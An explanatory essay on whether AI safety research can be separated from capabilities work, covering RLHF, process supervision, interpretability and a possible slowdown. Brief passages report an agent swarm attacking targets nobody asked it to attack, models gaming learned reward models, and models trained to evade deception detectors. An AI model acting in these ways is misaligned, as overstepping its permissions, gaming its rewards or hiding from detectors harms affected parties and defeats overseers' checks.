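# Can AI safety research be separated from general AI development, and continue when that development slows?

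## What is being separated: safety research, capabilities research and a slowdown

AI safety research aims to lower the chance that AI systems cause serious harm. It has developed alongside a much larger effort to make those systems more capable, often in the same companies and with the same people. In late 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

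Many people who worry about the pace of AI would like to treat safety research and capabilities research differently, for example by funding safety work without funding stronger systems, or by slowing capabilities research while safety research continues. Others answer that the two are too entangled for that. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it arises because people use "separate" in different senses and are vague about what would slow down.

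### Telling the two kinds of research apart

Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to let AI systems do more tasks, or do them better or more cheaply. Safety research is work that aims to reduce serious harm. The first definition is based on effect and the second on purpose, so a single project can meet both.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides safety research into four areas. Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring research helps people notice hazards, such as misuse or functions hidden inside a model. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model when it produces an output, mostly belongs to this area. Alignment research tries to make a system pursue what its developers and users intend, and here Hendrycks and Mazeika are mainly concerned with dishonesty, power-seeking and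 hazardous goals. Research on what they call systemic safety addresses problems in an AI system's surroundings, such as malicious uses of AI.

Training a larger model on more data is a clear example of capabilities research. The developer wants generally better answers and usually gets them. Anomaly detection is an equally clear example of safety research. An anomaly detector flags inputs unlike anything in the model's training data, so that a person or a fail-safe can step in before the model acts on a bad guess. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted detection performance against accuracy for models that classify ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. More accurate models tended to be better at detection too, but it was possible to improve detection without much gain in accuracy.

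Truthfulness is harder to classify as safety or capabilities research. A model can become more truthful by getting more facts right (accuracy), by stating a confidence that matches how often it is right (calibration), or by asserting only what it represents internally as true (honesty). A researcher who wants a truthful model for safety reasons can raise its score just by teaching it more facts, which is ordinary capabilities research. The researcher's intention therefore doesn't show which kind of research took place. Safety can also improve without a safety motive. Pretraining, the large first stage of training, makes models more accurate, and Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that it also improved several measures of robustness and monitoring.

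### Three claims that people run together

"Safety research is separable from AI development" can mean at least three things:

- Claim A: safety work can succeed without slowing development.
- Claim B: development can slow without stopping safety work.
- Claim C: safety work can go ahead without advancing capabilities.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. If every safety technique also made models more useful, claim C would be false, but claim A could still be true as long as the techniques arrived in time for each new generation of models. If interpretability added nothing to capability but researchers learned from it only when they studied the newest model, claim C would be true for interpretability, but claim B would be false under any slowdown that kept new models from researchers.

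Companies that both build frontier models (the most capable general models of their day) and fund safety research, most obviously Anthropic, have tended to rely on claim A. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "middle way" in which the company would build carefully, sell its models, and spend a substantial share of its effort on studying the risks. He then gives up claim A. He writes that investment in preventing harm is no longer enough, because capabilities have advanced much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, driven by AI's growing part in building the next AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. This is one executive's judgement, and he has a commercial stake in the outcome, but that stake mostly gives him a reason to oppose a slowdown, since a slower pace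 costs his company money.

Advocates of a pause or a slowdown need claim B to be true, at least if they want the extra time for research. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing for himself, argues that safety progress takes time, and that the effort fails if each generation of AI arrives before anyone has learned to make it safe. He adds that a company that drops out of the race could keep publishing safety research, probably with more of its resources than before, though it would fall behind the frontier. Whether falling behind would be a small setback or a ruinous one depends on how much safety research needs the newest models, and the laboratories have often said that it needs them.

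Funders and academic researchers rely most on claim C. The US National Science Foundation built a grant programme on it in 2023. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, starts from the premise that safety takes more than better accuracy and efficiency. The rules, as quoted in the Alignment Forum post *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, exclude proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better scores on standard tasks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) goes further and defines safety research as a set of goals measurably separable from general advances in capability. Claim C is true by definition for anyone who accepts this, but how much of what is now called safety research would qualify remains open. Ren and colleagues found that many common safety benchmarks closely track general ability.

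### Differential progress

The idea of speeding up the safe part of a technology relative to the dangerous part comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, preventing its development is probably impossible, because there are many independent powers, surveillance is limited, and there is often no rare material to control. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on a self-replicating weapon could end humanity. He argued that people can still influence how fast various technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order.

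He called the resulting policy differential technological development. The policy is to slow the "implementation" of dangerous technologies and speed up that of beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this means promoting vaccines, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. A development that helps attackers and defenders equally is neutral, with some exceptions depending on who has it.

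Bostrom's 2002 paper lists superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, on the grounds that its dangers would have to be faced eventually and that having it early would help with other risks. The paper therefore does not argue for slowing AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite it for a narrower point about the balance within AI research. They argue that other researchers will advance capabilities, and that safety researchers can improve safety more than that advance would on its own.

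Bostrom's wording also changed. By 2019 he was writing of retarding the "development" of dangerous technologies, in a passage quoted in *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the concept. Delaying a technology's invention is a different policy from delaying its use, though the change in wording may not mean much, since the earlier paper also refers to rates of development.

Differential progress means speeding up safety research relative to capabilities research, whatever the absolute speed of either. If safety research doubles its output while capabilities research grows by half, that is differential progress, even though stronger systems arrive sooner than before. Someone who believes claim A thinks the improved ratio is enough. Carlsmith argues that some safety work may take years, and that a better ratio does not provide that time. Amodei's proposals of November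 2026 try to link relative progress to absolute speed. Diario TI reported in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* that he wants regulators to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without equivalent improvements in safety. He named no values for the thresholds.

### How safety work adds capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for how much a piece of safety research also advances general capabilities. Their examples of general capabilities are accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and making sequences of decisions. They call the advance an externality because it is a side effect of pursuing a safety metric, not because it is bad. Its net effect on safety is mixed, since more intelligent models avoid some failures but can do more damage when they fail in other ways.

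In their test, the researcher measures how much a method improves the safety metric and how it affects a stand-in for general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet or reward in Atari games. The method must improve the safety metric more than ordinary progress would for the same change in general ability. In an invented example, models in general gain two points of anomaly detection for every point of accuracy. A method that adds two points of detection and one of accuracy then only matches ordinary progress, while one that adds two points of detection without changing accuracy exceeds it.

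One way safety work can add capability is by making systems do what users want. "Capability" can mean what a system is able to do or what people can get done with it, and almost any successful alignment work adds to the second. A model that follows instructions reliably is a better product, and a company will release it sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that training on people's preferences also tends to increase what a system is able to do when the preferences concern tasks such as summarising, answering questions or writing code, because "users prefer smarter models". Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety method that improved products, is the standard example. To limit these capability gains, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest modelling more lasting human values instead, such as knowledge, friendship and moral considerations.

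The other route is general insight. If a researcher works out why a network gives a certain answer, or how to give it a cleaner training signal, an engineer can use that finding to make the next network more capable. Carlsmith notes that people who fear such breakthroughs enough can argue against doing any conventional alignment research during a pause.

If a method makes a model more useful, tests of that model will usually show it straight away. But an insight may raise capabilities years later, in a system that someone else builds, and a test on the day of publication won't detect that. If Hendrycks and Mazeika's test finds no capability gain from a method, that is decent evidence that the method has no direct effect on capabilities, but rather weak evidence that the idea behind it will never raise them.

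They also answer researchers who say that safety work must advance capabilities because some long-term problems only appear in systems that reason well. They reply that there are already plenty of neglected and tractable safety problems, and that safety researchers can study stronger models once the rest of the field has built them. This seems right as a defence of claim C.

 

However, this reply depends on the rest of the field continuing to build stronger models. In a slowdown those models stop arriving, so the argument does not support claim B.

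### What a slowdown can act on

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of capabilities progress, and a pause is a slowdown that temporarily stops a stated activity. Someone can favour a slowdown but reject a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues in the same passage for slowing it down. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, his company, Anthropic, delayed the early training of its next model, paused the general release of new advanced models, and set a 14-day wait before staff could use a newly trained model to research future ones. These measures affect safety researchers differently.

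Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Delaying pretraining postpones the next generation of models, but only research that needs those models has to wait. Researchers can still study every existing model, and the delay can free staff for safety work.

Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model produces outputs, a scoring process rates them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this stage to make models better at tasks and to shape how they behave, so a blanket stop would also halt some safety training.

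Internal use begins once a company's own staff can work with a model, even if customers never do. Staff may use it to write code and run experiments for its successor. Restricting internal use can also shut out the company's safety researchers, unless the rule exempts them. According to Diario TI, Amodei's proposed law would require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could be used to help develop the next frontier models, but would exempt safety work.

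If a company pauses releasing models to customers, its own safety researchers still have full access to the unreleased models, but outside researchers do not. The pause also does little by itself to slow capabilities, which can keep improving inside the company.

That leaves research itself, the search for better algorithms and training methods, where claim B conflicts with claim C. Frontier training needs large amounts of computing hardware from a very specific supply chain, which regulators could monitor. Carlsmith thinks restrictions on algorithmic research would be much harder to verify. He nonetheless wants any collective slowdown to permit alignment research on real AI systems, since the slowdown is meant to provide time for that research. Inspectors would have to decide which experiments count as alignment research, and a laboratory that wanted to keep advancing capabilities would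 have an incentive to label its work that way.

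## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: a safety method that improved products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual counterexample to claim C, that safety work can go ahead without advancing capabilities. Researchers who worried about misaligned AI developed it to give a machine a goal that nobody knows how to write down. Five years later, OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. OpenAI's experiments leave little doubt that RLHF made language models more useful. It is far less clear how much RLHF sped up AI as a whole. People who argued about this in 2023 estimated anywhere from a few days to about four months.

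### How the method works

RLHF starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text. Developers usually train it first on human-written answers, so that it attempts what a user asks. A labeller then reads two of the model's answers to the same request and picks the better one. This is often easier than scoring each answer, and people can do it for tasks they couldn't perform themselves.

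A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each answer a single number, $r$, and the gap between two numbers fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose a user asks why there are tides. Answer A explains the moon's pull in three sentences, while answer B turns into a list of exam questions about the sea. The half-trained reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. From this gap of 1, it predicts a 0.73 probability that a labeller will choose A. Its error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeller's choice. If the labeller picks A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the labeller picks B, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores the other way, about 2.7 times as hard. Adding ten to both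 scores would not change the prediction or the loss, because both depend only on the gap.

The formula comes from a 1952 model of paired comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied it to clips of an agent's behaviour by adding up the reward over each clip. They compare it to the Elo system in chess, which uses the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

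In the last stage, developers train the main model by reinforcement learning, with the reward model scoring its answers to a large number of requests. Nobody has to read these answers, which is how a modest amount of human judgement can steer a long training run. But the reward model only approximates what people want, and a model that trains against it for long enough can find answers that score well and that people would dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

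$$\text{reward} = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the answer, and $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities the current model and the starting model give to that answer. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the reward falls by 0.3 for an answer that has become twenty times as likely as it was at the start.

### The history, 2017 to 2022

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on video games and simulated robots. They showed contractors pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The agent never saw the game's true score. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of a person's time was enough for most of the tasks. About an hour was enough for new ones such as a backflip, for which it is unclear how anyone would write a scoring rule by hand.

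The researchers, who included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, were motivated partly by safety. If a designer writes a simple scoring rule for scrambling an egg, the robot will often satisfy the rule without doing what the designer wanted, and the researchers tied this to wider concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from ours. They also wrote, in the same introduction, that overcoming the need for a well-specified reward would greatly expand the possible impact of reinforcement learning. Both purposes were there from the start, so I see the later products as consistent with the method's original aims.

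The language-model version came from OpenAI's alignment team. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and had learned only to predict text. When someone asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it replied with more story ideas instead of writing the story. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and to rank the model's outputs, between four and nine at a time. They called the models trained on this data InstructGPT.

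Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing in the alignment of existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. This was a large capabilities result, if capabilities research means work that lets systems do tasks better or more cheaply.

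The safety gains were less consistent. On tasks where the answer should come only from text the user supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but far more when instructed to be toxic. It was also no less biased. During training, the team had prioritized helpfulness to the user over avoiding harm.

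RLHF also lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax, and the team removed most of it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last stage of training. The lower scores pose a problem for Hendrycks and Mazeika's test for capabilities externalities. RLHF would have appeared to reduce capabilities slightly if those public tests had been used to measure general ability, because they did not measure how much more people could do with the model.

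OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free chat interface in late November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, according to a Reuters report quoted in a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

### What would have happened without RLHF

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, worked on RLHF at OpenAI until early 2021. He defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), two months after ChatGPT's release. He argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, because training on good examples worked nearly as well. He also argued that as RLHF came to matter more, it became more certain that somebody would have built it anyway. He "wildly" guessed that his own work at OpenAI, including some early training of language models, had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

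He weighed this small downside against several benefits. Researchers can't easily study how a basic solution fails, or persuade others that it fails, until someone has built it. More ambitious proposals also reuse parts of the basic solution. Debate, for example, has AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and it also needs a way to train a model on scarce and expensive human judgements.

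A critic in the comments thought that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic gave RLHF most of the credit, and had been saying for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models.

Experiments can partly settle whether training on good examples would have done nearly as well. InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons against OpenAI's largest model trained on human demonstrations alone, the same margin as in the tides example. That gap seems too large for the demonstration model to count as nearly as good, although InstructGPT had also benefited from extra data. Christiano compared two later OpenAI models, only the second of which used a reward model, and judged the difference to be real but modest. Other commenters pointed out that the two models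 might also have differed in their pretraining.

Another comparison is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so erratically in February 2023 that the critic called it "economically unviable". Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but another commenter thought that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. ChatGPT was also free and easy to use, unlike earlier models, which may explain some of its popularity. ChatGPT was never compared with a free, well-made chatbot without RLHF, which would have settled the matter. On this evidence, RLHF probably made ChatGPT noticeably better, but a worse ChatGPT might still have been a sensation.

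If RLHF did matter, the next question is how long someone else would have taken to build it. Christiano and colleagues had acknowledged in 2017 that their basic approach was not new. Other researchers had been learning rewards from people's rankings since about 2011, and the 2017 contribution was to make this work at scale. Christiano also thought that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman had safety motives too, and claimed that the only other capabilities laboratory to set up its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, where many of the staff came from OpenAI. But DeepMind had trained its Sparrow chatbot on human preferences by September 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Because DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper, though, Sparrow doesn't show how soon anyone would have built RLHF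 without that paper. A delay of a year or two seems more plausible than either no delay or a decade, but nobody has shown this.

The two sides disagreed less about the size of the effect than it first seemed. The critic was comparing $10 billion with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, and Christiano accepted an increase of 2–5% on that basis. He estimated that without ChatGPT's release, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic's estimate was closer to eight to sixteen weeks, on the grounds that this money would go more directly towards general intelligence and that a race would draw in less careful companies. Both estimates are only guesses, though they come from people who had thought about the subject for years.

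Christiano also replied that holding RLHF back would have gained little time. People would have underestimated language models for longer, and investment would have jumped later, once they noticed what the models could do. A commenter answered that people could use such a delay to decide not to rush. Christiano's prediction is more likely if nobody coordinates, but an agreed slowdown is meant to provide that coordination.

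Another commenter argued that Christiano's work was neutral if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and harmful if they would not have, because it advanced capabilities. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits before calling the total negative. He is right on both counts, but if RLHF was coming anyway, his team brought forward its commercial uses along with its safety benefits. The work was then worthwhile only if the head start helped safety researchers more than it helped companies.

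RLHF had little commercial value between 2017 and 2020, so an early start arguably gave researchers several years to work on its successors before companies cared about it. But Christiano conceded in the comments that most of the follow-up work had gone poorly with GPT-3 and seemed to have started working only later. He had expected methods such as debate to give interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than they needed. Researchers could therefore have spent those years on something else and picked up RLHF when others built it. This weakens his case more than the argument about revenue does.

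Christiano also thought that his critics had picked the wrong target, because safety-minded people had accelerated AI mainly by helping to train large language models, above all GPT-3. In his view, the field had long overvalued clever ideas and undervalued spending more on bigger models, and OpenAI corrected this sooner than others would have. The critic partly agreed, guessing that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. Google had invented the transformer, the network design behind all these models, but had at first decided against scaling up language models aggressively, so an equivalent of GPT-3 might have taken a long time to appear. If Christiano is right, the largest acceleration by safety-minded people is not evidence against claim C, because it came from a deliberate capabilities project and was not a side effect of safety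 research.

### Process supervision

The form of RLHF that OpenAI used for InstructGPT rewards a whole answer. In mathematics, this can reward bad reasoning, because a model sometimes makes a mistake and still reaches the right number. Process supervision instead rewards each step. It is one of several attempts to supervise work that people find hard to check, and researchers have since built benchmarks for this problem.

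In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a version of GPT-4. They trained one reward model on these labels and another only on whether final answers were correct. The step-by-step model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is right. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60, and a single step at 0.1 limits the score to at most 0.1.

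The researchers then generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition-style problems and used each reward model to pick one. The step-by-step model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems and the final-answer model for 72.4%. Taking the most common answer was correct for 69.6%. The two reward models had been trained on different sets of solutions, so the gap between them might not have come only from the type of feedback. The researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, and process supervision again produced the better results.

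Lightman and colleagues called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. Their explanation is that feedback on steps identifies where a solution went wrong, while a model given feedback only on the answer has to work that out. The claim of better performance is well supported for mathematics, and OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) restricts it to that domain. The team also argued that the method is safer because a model rewarded for steps that people endorse will reason in ways that people can follow, but they did not test this. They chose not to use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment could not show whether such training makes a model's reasoning more honest or easier to oversee.

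Process supervision is also a debatable example of safety research that happened to help capabilities. In a talk on the paper for OpenAI's forum, the speaker said his team, MathGen, was trying to make language models better at hard reasoning problems. That goal makes process supervision at least as much a capabilities project as a safety one, with an alignment benefit that its developers had good reason to point out.

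### From process supervision to reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to use its written reasoning, or chain of thought, productively. This clearly resembles process supervision, and some of the same people were involved. Hunter Lightman, the first author of the 2023 paper, discussed o1's development in an interview with Sequoia Capital, an investment firm. A news article by 陳, based on TechCrunch's reporting, describes MathGen as instrumental in OpenAI's work on reasoning models.

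The technical link between o1 and the alignment method is undocumented. *o1 a technical primer* says that OpenAI has kept quiet about the details, and *OpenAI o1*, a set of notes on the published material, lists the reward and the mixture of training data among the details OpenAI has not disclosed. OpenAI may have rewarded sound steps, correct final answers or both. Calling o1 a direct descendant of an alignment method is therefore a guess, although a shared team and research programme make some influence likely.

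Other researchers took up process supervision mainly to improve performance, as in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024). Results have been mixed. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing step-by-step reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in two standard collections, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. Work on the method continues with *LeanPRM* (2026), which takes its step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. These labels are cheaper than expert annotation and depend less on a model's assessment of each step.

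### Reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

In InstructGPT, reinforcement learning was a last training stage that took little compute and made an existing model easier to use. By 2025 developers were also using it to make models better at reasoning. Alex Wei, a member of MathGen, told Scientific American how his team had prepared a model that reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* describes models progressing from grade-school arithmetic to research mathematics in two years.

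Much of this newer training does not use human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, for example by comparing the final answer with a known correct one. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts this with learned reward models, which a system can game and which are hard to inspect. A program's check is harder to fool, but it only works where someone can specify what counts as correct. The original argument for RLHF was that nobody can specify this for many goals.

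This matters for any attempt to slow capabilities by restricting reinforcement learning, the training stage that OpenAI targeted with one of its pauses in August 2026. A rule could try to stop training on checkable tasks such as mathematics and code while allowing training on human judgements, on the theory that the first builds ability and the second shapes behaviour. Such a rule would cover much of the training behind reasoning models. But it would also have allowed InstructGPT, which learned its reward entirely from people's preferences and whose small model did better on users' requests than a model a hundred times its size.

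## Interpretability: basic findings about models, and whether to publish them

RLHF changes how a model behaves, so companies could put it straight into a product. Interpretability research usually only produces knowledge about a model, without changing it, so people often call it the most separable kind of safety research. It is a good candidate for claim B, that safety work can continue while development slows, because researchers can do much of it on small existing models. Claim C is less secure here, because designers of new AI architectures used at least one interpretability finding within a year of its publication.

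### What interpretability researchers do

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what computation the model's parameters perform on these tokens. They record the model's internal activity, form a hypothesis about what one component does, and switch that component off to see what changes. They need full access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give outsiders for their best models.

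Small and open models are often enough for interpretability research. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studied two-layer transformers and found that only three dimensions of the parameter space accounted for the appearance of induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than GPT-3. The field also extends beyond the frontier labs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has contributors at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but also at MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and non-profits such as EleutherAI. A pause in frontier training would leave most of these researchers with plenty to study, although some interpretability findings do need a frontier model.

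### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described the finding that architecture researchers took up. The team, at Anthropic, wanted to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its input text without retraining. They were partly motivated by safety, because in-context learning makes a model's behaviour after a long text harder to anticipate, and because it appeared abruptly during training, as dangerous behaviour also might.

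Attention heads are the components of a transformer that let each token draw information from earlier ones. An induction head is one that continues a repeated pattern. Suppose a document mentions a Dr Ilse Varga, and the word "Ilse" appears again a page later. A head in an earlier layer has already marked each token with the one before it, so "Varga" is marked as following "Ilse". The induction head finds that mark and makes the model more likely to produce "Varga" next. This works for names that never occurred in the training data, because the head applies a rule instead of looking up a memorised pair.

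Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers during training and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, at the same point where in-context learning improved sharply. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to match. In small models, switching off the heads removed much of the in-context learning. The researchers proposed that induction heads, including versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, might be responsible for most in-context learning in models of every size. They had strong causal evidence for small models with only attention layers, but only correlations for large models.

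Later work on somewhat larger models fits the proposal. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure*, the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models fell to chance on an artificial prediction task when researchers switched off all their induction heads. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

### From a circuit to a test for new architectures

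In a transformer, attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State-space models avoid this. They read the text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size, called the state:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the current token (as a list of numbers), $x_i$ is the state and $y_i$ is the output. In 2022 these models did well on audio but clearly worse than transformers on language.

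*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) looked for the reason with two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a model reads 30 tokens, one of which is a special marker. The marker appears again at the end, and the model must produce the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", then sees "a" and must answer "2". Existing state-space models failed the first task badly and were unreliable on the second. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked the ability to remember what followed a particular event or to compare tokens across the text.

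Fu and colleagues designed a new layer, H3, to supply both. One state-space component shifts its memory by one place at each step, which gives the layer access to the previous token. A multiplication then passes a value on only if the right key came just before it. A second component stores that value for the rest of the text, and another multiplication outputs it when the key appears again. The first step does the same job as the earlier head in the Varga example. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues sketch how two layers of attention would solve the recall task, and credit that construction to Olsson's team.

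The table gives their results. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Induction task, % correct | Associative recall, % correct | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – | – |
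| S4D (state-space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | – |

H3 came within 0.4 points of the transformer, while the older designs had trailed it by at least 3.4. Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids, which were H3 models with two attention layers and up to 2.7 billion parameters. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of the same size.

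*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) went further and removed attention altogether. Earlier state-space models updated their state by the same rule for every token, so they could not keep one token and ignore the next. Mamba computes parts of the rule from the current token. Gu and Dao wrote that they built on intuition from two artificial tasks, induction and selective copying, in which a model must reproduce certain tokens and skip the filler between them.

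A two-layer Mamba model trained on induction sequences of 256 tokens still solved the task perfectly at 1,048,576 tokens, about 4,000 times longer. No other method worked beyond twice its training length, though memory limits prevented tests of attention beyond 16,384 tokens. On ordinary language tests, the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba averaged 63.3%, compared with 59.1% for Pythia, an open transformer of the same size, and 61.7% for a Pythia model more than twice as large.

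### How much the safety finding contributed

Fu and colleagues say that the Anthropic paper by Olsson and colleagues inspired their artificial tasks. The induction task also exposed the weakness of older models more clearly than associative recall did. S4D looked nearly adequate on recall, at 86%, but scored only 36% on induction. Olsson and colleagues had given a reason to think that such a simple test mattered for language, and without that reason a team might not have built a whole layer around it.

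Other parts of H3 came from elsewhere. Fu and colleagues took associative recall from a 2016 paper on neural-network memory, and the multiplications from linear attention, an existing way to reduce the computation transformers need. Their faster algorithm for running the model on graphics chips was not based on induction heads. The table also contains some evidence against the importance of the induction task. Gated State Spaces did much worse than S4D on it but slightly better on real text. With two attention layers in each design, H3 was ahead of Gated State Spaces by only 0.2 points. Those two layers could presumably do the induction themselves, leaving little for H3's special design to add.

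The link to Mamba is even weaker. H3 had already solved the short induction task. Its weakness was in selective copying, a variant of a much older memory test. A model with H3's architecture and an older state-space layer scored 57.0% on selective copying, and 99.7% when Gu and Dao substituted their selective layer. According to Gu and Dao, the main obstacle to selection had been the amount of computation it required, which they overcame with a new algorithm. Mamba did build on H3's architecture, and Tri Dao worked on both, so some influence reached it indirectly.

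The induction-head paper therefore probably helped H3's designers diagnose the problem better and saved them some time. Nobody knows how much, but months seem more likely than years because so many of the other parts already existed. The models in these two papers were also tiny by frontier standards.

Researchers still use induction as a test. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) and *Geometric SSM* (2025) both use it to evaluate new architectures, and *Geometric SSM* makes it harder by replacing the single marker with a sequence of tokens. New architectures also create new work for interpretability researchers. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba needs longer contexts than transformers before induction emerges, because it builds up information gradually. If a safety finding helps to replace the transformer,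 researchers have to check which of their findings about transformers also hold for the new architecture.

### The argument over publishing

H3 alarmed some alignment researchers, who began arguing in 2023 about whether to publish interpretability work at all. Those in favour said that alignment is probably hard and needs many people, and that newcomers can't build on unpublished results. They also said that publishing brings criticism, which a young field needs, and may draw researchers away from capabilities work.

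Their opponents mostly feared publishing foundational insights. For example, an explanation of how networks store many concepts in few components could make models easier to inspect but also much cheaper to run. Most readers of a machine-learning paper want better models, and nobody can take an idea back once it is public. Publication could also weaken safety tests. If researchers publish a method for detecting deception inside a model, a developer may train models until the detector finds nothing, which could teach them to avoid the detector without making them honest.

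People disagree about how much an extra insight would help capabilities compared with alignment. Pessimists argue that improving capabilities is easier than alignment and employs more people, so any general finding will mostly serve capabilities. Optimists reply that if there are many easy ways to improve capabilities, one more makes little difference, while a rare insight into alignment could matter a great deal. They add that clever structural ideas have a poor record in AI, since larger models trained on more data usually outperform them. Attention is a major exception.

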